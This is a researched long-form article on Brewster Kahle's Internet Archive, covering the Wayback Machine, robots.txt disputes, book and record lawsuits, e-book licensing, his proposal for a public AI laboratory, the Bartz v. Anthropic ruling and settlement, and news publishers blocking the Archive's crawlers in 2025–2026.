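# Brewster Kahle's "universal access to all knowledge" in the age of AI

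## The mission and the Wayback Machine, from 1980

Brewster Kahle is an American computer engineer who founded the Internet Archive ("the Archive"), a nonprofit digital library in San Francisco, in 1996. The Archive collects web pages, books, music, television and software and offers them free online. Its best-known service is the Wayback Machine, which opened in 2001 and lets anyone look up saved copies of web pages by address and date. Kahle describes its mission as "universal access to all knowledge".

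Kahle means the phrase literally. He gave a talk, *Universal Access to All Knowledge* (2011), to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking and published the talk under the line "All knowledge, to all people, for all time, for free". "All knowledge" included the 3 million books that the Archive had digitised by then, with 29 scanning machines adding another thousand a day, along with concerts, films and 20 channels of television that it taped around the clock. He worried about "for all time". He told the audience that the Library of Alexandria is most famous for burning, so the Archive kept copies in Egypt and Amsterdam and moved every file to new storage media every five years. He said he would not sleep well until there were five or six backup sites. Book and music publishers later took the Archive to court over the "for free" part.

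### One idea since 1980

Kahle dates the plan to 1980, when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2025 he told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group allied with the Archive, that a friend had called him an idealist and a technologist and asked what a better world with his technology would look like. He found this extremely hard to answer and came up with two ideas, protecting people's privacy and building a library of everything. The library seemed too obvious, so he tried privacy first and worked on chips to encrypt voice conversations, but he could not make them cheaply enough for the people he wanted to help.

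The chip work brought him to MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, where Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and the computer designer Danny Hillis wanted to build a "thinking machine". Kahle has described it as a computer large enough to search everything. Nobody could read a whole library of everything, so he saw the AI project as the part of the library that would find the right page. He graduated in 1982, helped launch the company Thinking Machines, and became a principal designer of its supercomputer, the Connection Machine.

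In 1989, Kahle invented WAIS (Wide Area Information Servers), a system for publishing and searching text over the internet. Nieman Lab's *After 25 years, Brewster Kahle and the Internet Archive are still working* reprints an eyewitness account from 1991. Kahle typed "Is there any information about Biology?" and sent the question to a server that held only a list of other servers and their contents. It returned the names of biology collections around the world. He picked some, sent them a narrower question, and received documents. His company WAIS Inc. put publishers such as the *New York Times* online, and in 1995 he sold it to America Online for $15 million, according to The Irish Times' *Brewster's millions*. About $400,000 of that went into starting the Archive.

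Kahle founded the nonprofit Internet Archive and the company Alexa Internet on the same day in 1996. According to the historian Ian Milligan in *Averting the Digital Dark Age* (2024), Alexa was to copy the web to build commercial navigation tools, and the Archive was to look after the copies permanently. Amazon bought Alexa in 1999.

Early documents suggest that Kahle's interest in AI predates the fame of chatbots. In November 1996 he submitted an article to *Scientific American*, and the Archive later republished his draft in *Looking back on “Preserving the Internet” from 1996* (2025). The draft ends with the hope that machines and digital libraries might help people with questions like "How should I raise my children?" In *Archiving Digital Cultural Artifacts* (1998), the library scholar Peter Lyman and Kahle recommended the collection to academics for research on pattern finding and artificial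 intelligence. In a 2021 anniversary speech Kahle recalled planning for "these new AI things that we knew were coming". But around the same time he told Nieman Lab that "we're almost nowhere" on the laboratory's old aim of giving people context for what they read.

### Why the web came first, and how a page is saved

Kahle started his library of everything with web pages rather than books because he thought the web was the most fragile medium. Print publishers sell copies to readers and libraries, and those copies often outlive the publisher. But a web page, he explained to EFF, exists in one copy on one machine, so if the owner edits or deletes it, the earlier text is gone. That leaves the publisher as the only librarian, which Kahle calls "a really bad idea".

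Storing the web was also affordable. AltaVista, the leading search engine before Google, held the whole web in hardware the size of two Coke machines, and Kahle went to look at it. In the 1996 draft, he calculated that 50 million pages at 30 kilobytes each would take up 1.5 terabytes. At the prices he listed, that much hard disk would have cost about $300,000, and tape in a robotic cabinet about $30,000. The Archive used disk for the small part that people would request often and tape for the rest.

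The Internet Archive saves web pages using a crawler, a program that automatically downloads a page, finds its links to images and other pages, downloads those, and repeats the process. Following links misses many pages, so the Archive also takes in feeds of new addresses. Sawood Alam, research lead for the Wayback Machine, lists several in the Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), including a live stream of Wikipedia edits and IndexNow, a scheme that reports new pages soon after they appear. Readers can also submit addresses through a service called Save Page Now.

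When the crawler requests a page, the website's server returns a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". The Archive stores the response as a snapshot, a copy of the page at that moment. An index records the date, time and status code of every visit to every address. Users search this index by typing an address into the Wayback Machine, then choose a date, and the service rebuilds the page from the stored files. The rebuilt page may combine text and images saved on different days. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, introduced timestamps for the parts of a page because people now use snapshots as legal evidence.

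Coverage is patchier than Kahle's usual description, in which the Archive copies every page of every website every two months. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine's own holdings. Half had seven snapshots or fewer, and the crawlers did not visit 83% of them at all in 2021. Many of those addresses were dead by then, so the figure doesn't show that the Archive neglected them. But a reader who wants to know what an article said on a particular afternoon may find no copy from that week. The Archive covers home pages much better than the pages beneath them.

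### The Archive and robots.txt

Since 1994 website owners have been able to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages by placing a text file called robots.txt on the site. The request can apply to all crawlers or only to named ones, but crawlers can ignore it. To keep out a crawler that does, the owner needs a hard block, where the server refuses to deliver the page.

Kahle at first let owners keep their material out of the Archive. In the 1996 draft, he imagined a student who posts pictures of a boyfriend and later wants to remove the page. He admitted that he had no settled answer, and proposed letting authors exclude their material while everyone worked out the larger questions. In 2003 he told Voice of America that the Wayback Machine would immediately delete any site whose owner did not want it there. Owners usually opted out through their site's robots.txt file. Under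 the removal policy of those years, quoted on the archivist's blog inkdroid, changing that file could stop further copying and withdraw pages the Archive already displayed.

That second effect caused trouble, because the Wayback Machine applied a site's current robots.txt file to its old snapshots. If a business closed and a dealer in web addresses bought its name and put up a robots.txt file to keep search engines out, the old site's whole history disappeared from view. In *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (April 2017), Graham argued that owners write these files for search engines, to hide duplicate pages or large files that an archive wants to keep. A few months earlier, the Archive had stopped consulting the files on US government and military sites when crawling or displaying pages, and it was now looking to do the same more broadly. One reader replied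 that he could not see his own former website because a later buyer of the address had blocked it.

Others disliked the plan. inkdroid (2017) called it a step backwards and defended robots.txt as an imperfect but necessary part of a conversation between publishers and archives. A commenter under Graham's post asked how he could now keep his site ephemeral, as he had intended. Graham's answer was that site owners who objected could write to the Archive and ask for removal. This works only for owners who know that the Archive has copied their sites.

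Kahle's view has hardened since 1996. In July 2025 he wrote to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, under the subject line *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (2025). The group was discussing whether to add terms about AI to robots.txt. Kahle objected that many robots.txt files do not reflect what the site's owner wants, because a technician often adds one to fix a temporary problem and nobody removes it. His example was a deputy librarian of Congress who repeatedly tried and failed to lift a block on public domain material on the library's own website. Kahle has a stake in the matter because he runs a large crawler, but his example is a good one.

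The Archive's present policy has to be inferred, because Graham's 2017 post gave a direction but no date. The Archive seems to have followed through on its general crawls. Luu added a note to *The googlebot monopoly* in 2021 that the Archive had begun saving posts despite a robots.txt block. Owners who want their pages removed still write to the Archive, and Kahle said in April 2026 that requests from authors about their own work are mostly no problem. Archive-It, the subscription service libraries use to run their own crawls, has kept the older default. Its crawlers respect robots.txt unless the librarian turns on a rule named "Ignore Robots.txt", according to Archive-It's help pages. For the general crawls, robots.txt no longer guarantees that a site will be left out, so a publisher who wants to be certain needs a hard block. This became important when news sites began blocking the Archive's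 crawlers.

### The "digital dark age" and the 100-day page

Others shared Kahle's fear of loss in the 1990s. A "digital dark age" is a feared future in which much of the present cannot be studied because its digital records were lost or became unreadable. Milligan finds the worry well established by January 1995, when the computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg warned in *Scientific American* that digital documents might not survive. Terry Kuny used nearly the same phrase in the title of a paper he gave at an international library conference in Copenhagen in 1997, "A Digital Dark Ages?". In February 1998 Hillis told a meeting in Los Angeles that the period might be a blank to future historians. The writer Stewart Brand reported the remark a year later in *Escaping the Digital Dark Age*. Brand added that we can read Galileo's correspondence from the 1590s but not Minsky's from the 1960s, an example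 that Overland's *The digital dark age* (2015) repeats. Hillis and Minsky were the two men who had drawn Kahle into the thinking-machine project.

Most of these people worried about old disks and file formats. Kahle wrote about that too, noting that Gutenberg's books are still legible while a 15-year-old computer disk often is not, but his main concern was deletion. The draft of the article that *Scientific American* printed as *Preserving the Internet* (1997) begins with the burned manuscripts of Alexandria and the early films that studios recycled for their silver.

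Kuny was not persuaded that Kahle had the remedy. According to Whiffin's report from the conference, *Representatives on the Standing Committee on Preservation and Conservation*, he called the Archive "at best, a fuzzy snapshot" of whatever was easiest to reach, since most material sat in databases that crawlers could not enter. Alam's 2026 list of obstacles still includes database content, along with logins, paywalls and sites that block bots. Milligan, however, concludes that librarians and engineers had averted the dark age by 11 September 2001, when the Archive, the Library of Congress and others were saving websites within hours of the attacks, though he adds that this depends on continued funding.

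Kahle's favourite piece of evidence is his claim that the average web page lasts 100 days, which Mooney (2026) repeated in April 2026 in *Brewster Kahle Is a Creative Force*. Taylor (2011), in *The Average Lifespan of a Webpage*, traced the figure for the Library of Congress and found three versions: 44 days in *Scientific American* in 1997, 75 days in an academic journal in 2001 and 100 days in the *Washington Post* in 2003. All three came from Kahle. His draft for *Scientific American* gives 75 days rather than the published 44, and doesn't explain how he got it. The *Post* article, which survives as Weiss, *Web Sites Are Here Today Gone Tomorrow*, also quotes him as saying that "this is no way to run a culture". In 1998 he and Lyman wrote that the typical page was about two months old. This is a page's age rather than its lifespan, and on a web that doubles every year most pages are young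 even if none disappear.

Researchers at Old Dominion University observed in *Not Your Parents' Web* (2021) that every version of the figure for a web page's lifespan rests on work done between 1996 and 2003, and they set out with the Archive to measure it again. In the resulting study, Garg and colleagues took each address that was dead in 2023 and measured the time from its first successful snapshot to the first error after its last successful one. The median was 2.3 years. Home pages lasted 8.8 years and pages deeper in a site 1.3 years.

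These figures are biased too. The team measured each page's life up to the first recorded error, which may come long after the page died, and had to drop addresses with only one snapshot, which probably include many of the shortest-lived. Both choices lengthen the estimate, while leaving out pages that are still alive shortens it. A page also counts as living as long as its address works, even if its owner has completely rewritten it. Even so, 100 days looks far too short as an estimate of how long an address lasts, and Alam, writing for the Internet Archive itself, now describes Kahle's numbers as dating from the early days of the web. Switching to the newer figure would barely weaken Kahle's case, because a news article is nearly always a page deep in a site, and sixteen months is still a short life for something that people cite.

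### A trillion pages

The Wayback Machine held 150 billion pages at the time of Kahle's 2011 talk and 668 billion around the Archive's 25th anniversary in 2021. It passed one trillion in October 2025.

Many people reach those pages through Wikipedia, without visiting the Archive. The Archive saves the pages that Wikipedia's footnotes cite, and its software finds dead links and points them to a snapshot. Kahle told EFF in 2025 that 22 million links had been repaired, and he told Mooney in April 2026 that the total was 26 million, with about 10,000 more each day. Alam's figure from the same month, more than 30 million, covers hundreds of wikis. The software can repair a footnote only if a crawler reached the cited page while it was still online.

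## Lawsuits, licences and Kahle's case for public AI, 2020 to 2026

The Archive also links book citations in Wikipedia to scanned books, so that a click opens the cited page. Four of the largest book publishers sued the Archive over its lending of scanned books, and Kahle was still fighting the lawsuit when he began to call for a public AI laboratory.

### The book and record lawsuits

The Archive lent its scans through controlled digital lending. For each printed copy it held, it lent one scan to one reader at a time, with the same copy protection that publishers put on their e-books. Other readers joined a waiting list. Kahle wrote in *Time* in 2021 that hundreds of libraries had lent books this way over the previous decade.

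In March 2020 the pandemic closed schools and libraries, and more than a hundred libraries signed a statement asking the Archive to help. The Archive dropped its waiting lists so that any number of people could borrow the same scan at once, and called this the National Emergency Library. It planned to run the library for 14 weeks but stopped two weeks early. By then Hachette, HarperCollins, John Wiley and Penguin Random House had sued. They objected to the Archive's ordinary lending as well as the emergency version, and argued that owning a printed book doesn't give anyone the right to make and distribute a digital copy. The publishers already licensed e-books to libraries for a fee, and the Archive was offering readers the same books without paying it.

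A federal judge in New York ruled for the publishers in 2023, and the appeals court agreed on 4 September 2024. The courts had to decide whether the Archive's copying was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market. The appeals judges accepted that the Archive was not lending for profit. But they found that it had copied whole books for the same purpose as the originals, which was reading. They also found that the free scans competed with the publishers' own e-books. This reasoning applied to one-copy-one-reader lending too, so the Archive would have lost even without the emergency library, though the publishers might never have sued without it.

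Kahle responded mildly at first, writing that the Archive respected the outcome and had removed more than 500,000 books from lending, with many more to follow. By November 2025 he was telling Ars Technica that the suit "wiped out the Library". That fairly describes what ordinary borrowers lost, but according to his own 2024 post, the Archive kept its scans and readers with print disabilities could still borrow millions of them. People arriving from Wikipedia could also still read short passages. In 2026 Kahle told Mooney that the Wikipedia links were part of the reason for the suit, because publishers apparently don't want people to check facts there. That is hard to accept, since the publishers were complaining about whole books and the short passages stayed open.

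Record companies sued the Archive in 2023 over its Great 78 project, which digitises the brittle 78-rpm discs used before vinyl. They sought nearly $700 million, according to American Libraries' *Newsmaker* (2025). The Archive runs on about $30 million a year, so losing would probably have forced it to close. The two sides settled in September 2025 without publishing the terms, and no court decided whether the digitising was lawful.

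### Renting books

Kahle's broader complaint is that libraries can seldom buy e-books. A library that buys a printed book can lend it until it falls apart and send it to other libraries. With most e-books, the library pays for access for a limited time or a limited number of loans. The file usually stays with a vendor, so the library has nothing to preserve, and when the contract ends it pays again or loses the title. Kahle told EFF that licensing is "probably structurally the worst thing" facing libraries, in a year when he was also worried about book bans and budget cuts.

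His fullest account is in EDUCAUSE's *Libraries at Risk*, a 2025 interview. He said libraries were turning into "a Netflix of books", where titles appear and vanish and a publisher can change the text in every library at once. Vendors can also watch what people read. This extends to books his old objection to the web, that the publisher holds the only copy. He told Mooney that publishers do alter e-books, journals and magazines, and that the Archive knows because it records them, but he gave no examples.

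Kahle doesn't think cost or technology forces libraries to rent. The Archive has digitised 8 million books and 5 million periodical issues, and he told EDUCAUSE that the text alone would fit on a thumb drive and run from a $1,500 computer.

Publishers have a reasonable argument about price. Libraries replace printed books that wear out, but an e-book lasts forever and readers can borrow it from home. If a library could buy one file and lend it indefinitely, publishers and authors would lose the repeat sales. But this only justifies higher prices or a fee for each loan. A library could pay on those terms and still keep a permanent copy, which is what Kahle most wants.

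Legislation hasn't helped Kahle much so far. In a 2021 article, he praised Maryland for unanimously passing a bill to make publishers license e-books to libraries on reasonable terms, but a federal judge struck down the law the following year. After its 2024 court defeat, the Archive put more money into buying e-books outright from the few publishers willing to sell them. Kahle accepts that libraries should pay for books. He told EDUCAUSE that there is enough money in the system "to get authors paid" if libraries spend it on purchases.

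### A laboratory built on library collections

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Kahle wrote an Internet Archive post about chatbots' tendency to make things up and state them with authority. His remedy was the parental advice to "Look it up!" The Archive and AI companies could build an add-on that searched the Archive's books, newspapers and broadcasts for evidence for and against a chatbot's claim, and showed it to the user. The software that repairs Wikipedia's footnotes was a working model. Kahle also expected a steep rise in AI-written text, which would make the Archive's collection more valuable because most of it was published before then.

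These are the AI dangers he has discussed most directly, along with the concentration of power in a few companies. He hoped the add-on would make propaganda easier to challenge. One reader replied that GPT-4 had just written a fake research paper with real citations that didn't support it. This is a good objection, because a link to a source is only useful if someone checks that the source supports the claim.

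The same post called for a "Public AI Research laboratory" that could mine large collections "without rights issues arising". Kahle presented the idea at a workshop run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, in the Archive's building on 10 and 11 July 2023. The institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2023* lists his talk as "Public AI Research Lab", and the workshop report, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023), includes the organisers' summary of it. Under his proposal, libraries would pool their data, starting perhaps with climate material, and add government documents, public web pages and reports that never went through a publisher. The laboratory would need specialised chips, AI researchers, and climate scientists to say what they wanted from it. At the same workshop, Jan Leike of OpenAI described plans for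 keeping superintelligent AI under control, while Kahle, at least in the summary, focused on the good a laboratory could do.

By then, others were using "public AI" in a narrower sense. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines it as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Joshua Tan, a co-author, attended the July workshop. Kahle has libraries and nonprofits in mind, and he has talked more about what public AI should be used for than about who should govern it. When he praised "public AI that is respectful" to EFF in September 2025, his interviewer, Cindy Cohn, explained that it meant tools not controlled by just one company. Kahle agreed and blamed weak antitrust enforcement for today's "behemoth companies".

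The Archive had meanwhile been using AI on its own collections. According to the Internet Archive, the developer Drini Cami said at its annual celebration in October 2023 that a model for finding the edges of scanned pages had doubled the speed of that step. AI also helped staff write descriptions of magazines and newspapers in 10 minutes instead of 40. The Archive argued in comments to the US Copyright Office that year that libraries should be able to offer generative AI tools to the public.

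### Old farm records

In the EFF interview, Kahle gives the example of agricultural records from the 20th century. As the climate warms, he said, pests that used to live only in Mexico have reached Louisiana and Texas, so what farmers once wrote about them matters again. He thinks people will find such records by talking to machines, not by keyword search.

Suppose a grower in Louisiana finds an unfamiliar insect on a crop. Decades ago an agricultural station further south may have published a bulletin describing the insect and what controlled it. The Archive scans the bulletin, and software turns the images into text. A keyword search may still miss it, because the grower has never heard of the bulletin and may use a different name for the insect, perhaps in a different language. A newer kind of search converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get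 similar numbers. It converts the grower's question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. A language model can then explain those passages and link to the original page.

The search step works with pictures too. In a guest post for the Internet Archive, Daniel Van Strien of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, tried it on images from a collection of artists' websites. Searching for "landscape photograph" returned landscapes, though he said the search wasn't perfect.

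Kahle was describing a possibility, and he named no farmer who had already benefited. Old advice can also be bad, for instance if it recommends a pesticide that has since been banned. But the example explains his enthusiasm. Libraries have spent centuries and billions of dollars on collections that hardly anyone uses, and he thinks AI could open them to "kind of anybody".

He has kept to this position since. In November 2025 he told Ars Technica that he was not "black and white" on AI. In April 2026 he said to Mooney, "We're way into AI. But just not by the people you think." His examples this time were river surveys and decades of fish studies from Canada. Asked whether he supported some uses of AI, he said "Absolutely", and then criticised policies that favour Big Tech. In September 2026 he spoke with Stephen Wyber of IFLA, the international federation of library associations. The recording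 was released in October in Future Knowledge's *The Internet Archive at 30*. According to the notes, the two discussed how libraries can use AI without giving up their role as stewards of knowledge.

### "A game with many winners"

Kahle wants "a game with many winners". He used the phrase with EDUCAUSE to describe publishing, not AI, and meant lots of authors, some of them paid, lots of small publishers and booksellers, and lots of libraries serving their own towns. His colleague Joy Chesbrough had already mentioned "many winners" and AI research in the same sentence at the 2023 celebration. Kahle made the connection himself with Mooney, saying that AI tools need accompanying policies "so you don't end up with just a few gigantic winners". He wants 300 Canadian institutions to use AI on their own collections, and fears that Canadians will come to depend on American or Chinese giants.

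Copyright matters here because Kahle worries that lawsuits and settlements will leave AI to the few companies able to pay. In May, Kahle (2025) warned in *Protect Fair Use, Especially Now* that recent writings about generative AI could weaken fair use for everyone, including libraries, but he didn't say which writings he meant. Six weeks later, a court ruled on fair use in a generative AI case against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

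Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic. According to the *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and so was scanning the books Anthropic had bought. He also ruled that downloading and keeping pirated books was not fair use, according to Hogan Lovells' summary of the decision, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

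The Archive welcomed the ruling within a week. Internet Archive's *A Win for Fair Use Is a Win for Libraries* (2025), by staff member Chris Freeland, argued that the decision strengthened the legal ground on which libraries scan books and save web pages. It also wrongly called the plaintiffs publishers. Freeland was concerned that Alsup had counted it in Anthropic's favour that the company destroyed each printed book after scanning it, so that one copy replaced another. A library that exists to keep books can't do that. Landymore's *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* (2026) supported this concern, reporting that AI companies were buying rare books and destroying them after scanning, even when almost no other copies remained.

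Many of the Archive's readers were dismayed. One asked how Anthropic could win when the Archive, which had also scanned printed books, had lost. The most likely reason is that Anthropic kept its scans to itself, while the Archive lent its scans to the public. The Authors Guild, in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, does not accept that this difference justifies Alsup's reasoning. It argues that the Archive's defeat had established that changing a book's format is not a new use, and that doing so without permission can badly damage the author's market.

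The authors argue more broadly that a company that builds a product from their books should pay them. Alsup had compared their fear of competition from AI to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. A reader of the Archive's post, Patty A. Gray, answered that a human writer takes months or years over one book, while Claude could produce them by the dozen. This objection seems to deserve more weight than Alsup gave it. Another California judge, who ruled for Meta the same week, said that such copying will often be illegal. Buying one copy of a book pays its author for one reader, which is a poor measure of what the book is worth to an AI company.

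### What the settlement cost

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, whether or not the owner can prove a loss. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the number of works at 482,460, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million to more than $70 billion. Anthropic settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

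Some observers reached the same conclusion as Kahle. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s AI Lawsuit Settlement May Not Go Through* describes a worry that only the largest companies could afford such sums, and notes that Anthropic had just raised $13 billion. Patently-O's *Anthropic Settles the Authors’ Class Action on Training Data* (2025) likewise treats Anthropic's willingness to settle as a sign that it was a rich market leader. Two months before the deal, Authors Alliance's *What Happens if the AI Copyright Class Actions Settle?* (2025) had suggested that the biggest AI companies might have their own reasons to settle, since most had shown they were willing to pay for licences.

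But the settlement is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests. Bloomberg Government's *An Anthropic Deal Won’t Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* points out that Anthropic paid for acquiring books through piracy, and that the deal sets no price for training on lawfully obtained books. Under Alsup's ruling, a small laboratory could buy second-hand books, scan them and train on them without permission.

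A small laboratory would still have to trust that other judges will agree with Alsup, and could be sued before they rule. ROSS Intelligence, a startup that used summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool, closed in 2021 because the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled that its copying was not fair use. The decision doesn't settle whether training generative AI is fair use, because the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI and ROSS had copied from the company it meant to compete with. But the case does show that a lawsuit can close a small company years before the courts decide who was right. Large companies can avoid the uncertainty by paying for licences, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* expects more of them to do so as courts narrow fair use.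 In that respect Kahle's fear looks well founded.

His own laboratory would be less exposed than most, because he proposed to build it on material without rights problems. Government documents and old farm bulletins may be enough for climate research, but they won't be enough for every subject, since US copyright can last 95 years and much 20th-century material is still protected. Other libraries are trying to bring in more books. Dan Cohen describes a project in which HathiTrust, a shared collection of scanned books with more than 200 member libraries, is working with Authors Alliance and Northeastern University on AI tools for readers and researchers. The project looks close to what Kahle has in mind, although he told EDUCAUSE that HathiTrust is one of the large nonprofit collections that lock libraries in.

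To pay authors without shutting out smaller developers, Patently-O suggests a collective or statutory licence that would let anyone train on books for a standard fee, possibly with an opt-out for authors. It would not remove any books from libraries, so it would avoid the harm that Kahle sees in e-book licences. Whether it worked would depend on the fee. At the $3,000 a work that Anthropic paid, the Archive's entire annual budget would cover 10,000 books, fewer than the Archive scans in four days.

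## News sites shut out the Archive's crawlers, 2025 and 2026

Websites that sell their text to AI companies don't want those companies to find free copies. They fear proxy scraping, in which an AI company takes material from a third party's copy, such as a snapshot in the Wayback Machine. In August 2025 the discussion site Reddit barred the Archive from copying its forums for this reason. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* points out that Reddit was selling the same material to AI companies.

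News publishers were taking similar steps. Press reports usually say that they "block" the Archive, a word that covers measures with different effects. Some stop new snapshots, some let the Archive keep copying but hide the copies, and some may have no effect.

### How a site keeps the Archive out

The mildest measure is two lines in the site's robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow: /
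```

The first line names one of the Archive's crawlers, and the second is a request that it not visit any address on the site. If the second line were "Disallow: /news/", the request would cover only addresses whose path begins with /news/. These lines don't affect Google's crawler. The Archive no longer reliably obeys robots.txt, so they may not keep its crawler out.

With a hard block, the publisher's server identifies the crawler by its declared name or network address and returns an error instead of the article, so the Archive can't make a usable new snapshot. The block doesn't affect older snapshots, which are stored on the Archive's own machines.

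A publisher needs the Archive's help to hide old snapshots. The Archive can exclude a site from the Wayback Machine, so that anyone who looks up an address there sees a notice instead of a list of dates. It can also leave a site out of its API, which other programs use to request data. In either case, the Archive could still keep the copies and show them again later.

### From Reddit to the local newspaper chains

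Reddit's block was of the kind that stops new copying. It should have left earlier snapshots of the forums where they were.

In 2021, before AI chatbots became popular, *The New York Times* began to disallow ia_archiver, a crawler linked to the Archive, in its robots.txt file (The Intercept, 2023). The crawler belonged to Alexa, a company Kahle founded alongside the Archive, which had given the Archive more than 3 petabytes of crawled pages between 1996 and the end of 2020. Those deliveries had apparently stopped by the time the *Times* acted, so the request probably made little difference.

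The *Times*'s second attempt was more effective. At the end of 2025 it added archive.org_bot to its robots.txt file, and in January 2026 it confirmed to Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, Harvard's journalism site, that it was also "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers. Their reporting is the source of most of what is known about these blocks. The older articles evidently stayed available, since the newspaper complained that the Wayback Machine gave "unfettered access" to its work. In a podcast the Archive published that May as Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director*, Graham said that a senior researcher at the *Times* had recently thanked him for material the newspaper couldn't find in its own archives.

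*The Guardian* has been less restrictive than the *Times*. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), it does not block the Archive's crawler, although EFF wrote in March that it seemed to be "following suit." The newspaper arranged with the Archive to remove its content from the API and filter its articles out of the Wayback Machine's interface, where its regional home pages and topic pages still appear. The Archive can keep saving new articles, but ordinary readers will have trouble finding new or old ones. This is a much bigger problem for someone checking a story today than for a historian in fifty years, provided that the Archive keeps the copies and someone eventually lifts the filter.

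The *Financial Times* blocks every bot that tries to copy its paywalled articles, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Internet Archive, according to the Nieman Lab report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. Most of its stories are behind the paywall, so usually only the free ones reach the Wayback Machine. The block doesn't remove snapshots that the Archive already has.

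*The Atlantic* was also blocking the Archive's crawlers by April 2026, when its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, published a video explaining why. Hackaday (2026) describes this as a blanket block, which would stop new snapshots but leave existing ones in place.

Newspaper chains own the largest group of sites that block the Archive's crawlers. During 2025, USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the biggest newspaper owner in the United States, added two crawler names, archive.org_bot and ia_archiver-web.archive.org, to its papers' robots.txt files. Some of the papers went further and hid their past snapshots in the Wayback Machine along with any new ones. In January, anyone who looked up the *Des Moines Register* there found a message saying that the address "has been excluded".

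By May, four more chains were disallowing the Archive on many of their sites: McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. Alden Global Capital, the investment firm that owns the last two, had run an editorial in more than 60 of its daily papers in July 2025 demanding that AI companies ask permission and pay for the journalism they train on. The evidence about these four chains comes from their robots.txt files. Disallow entries in these files should no longer hide old snapshots, and they prevent new ones only if the publisher has named the right crawler and the Archive chooses to comply.

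### Nieman Lab's two counts

Deck and Tameez used the journalist Ben Welsh's database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news sites. The Archive hadn't answered their question about which crawlers it used, so they searched the files for four names that Dark Visitors, a service that tracks crawlers, had linked to the Archive. In January 2026, 241 of the sites, about a fifth, disallowed at least one of the four.

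Most of the 241 sites counted in January belonged to USA Today Co. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, put the company's share at about 80%, but they gave 87% in their original report. The higher figure fits their other numbers better. USA Today Co. owned 18% of the sites in Welsh's database, or about 210, which is 87% of 241, and all of them disallowed the same two crawlers. That leaves about 31 sites limiting the Archive among the roughly 957 with other owners, or about 3%, and the lower figure would raise this only to 5%. So in January the practice was largely one company's policy, and news publishers in general were far more worried about AI companies than about the Archive. According to the Reuters Institute, around half of the sites in the database were already disallowing OpenAI's crawler in 2024.

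In May the total was 382 sites in ten countries, 93% of them in the United States. Of these, 342 were local. Deck and Tameez write that the number of sites blocking the Archive has continued to rise, and it probably has. But the difference between 241 and 382 doesn't measure the rise, because they changed their method in two ways.

They searched for seven crawler names instead of four, after confirming that Heritrix and two variations on that name also belonged to the Archive. A site that had disallowed Heritrix for years would therefore have been counted for the first time in May. They also added sites that were not in Welsh's database, after checking the robots.txt files themselves. Some of those sites may already have had the same entry in January, but they weren't checked then. Because the enlarged sample is no longer a fixed list, the May total of 382 can't be converted to a percentage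 of news sites and compared with the one-fifth found in January.

Some of the 382 sites may not be blocking the Archive. Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine doesn't use crawlers called ia_archiver, ia_archiverbot or ia_archiver-web.archive.org. They still counted sites that disallow the last of these, because publishers list it believing it is the Archive's. That is a reasonable way to count publishers who want to keep the Archive out, but a site that lists only that name isn't blocking a crawler the Wayback Machine uses. A site that lists only Archive-It is asking the libraries that subscribe to that service not to crawl it, but isn't blocking the Archive's general crawls. The USA Today Co. papers also list archive.org_bot, so these doubts don't apply to them.

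The mistake matters more for another widely repeated number. WIRED reported in April that 23 major news sites were blocking ia_archiverbot, according to the AI-detection company Originality AI. Graham says the Archive doesn't use this name either, so the figure is poor evidence of what the Archive can save. Fortune (2026) then described the 23 sites as part of Nieman Lab's 241, although the two counts looked for different crawler names.

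Counting robots.txt entries can also miss real restrictions. *The Guardian* hides its articles without disallowing the crawler, and a server can refuse a crawler that is not listed in its robots.txt file. The May total is best read as evidence that, in Deck and Tameez's words, many of the largest local publishers are "at least attempting to limit" the Archive. Techdirt's headline, *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), is more definite than the data justify. Graham's remark in the May podcast that "very few" news organisations had taken measures like the *Times*'s could also be true, because the *Times* enforces its refusal and most of the sites in the count are only known to have made a request.

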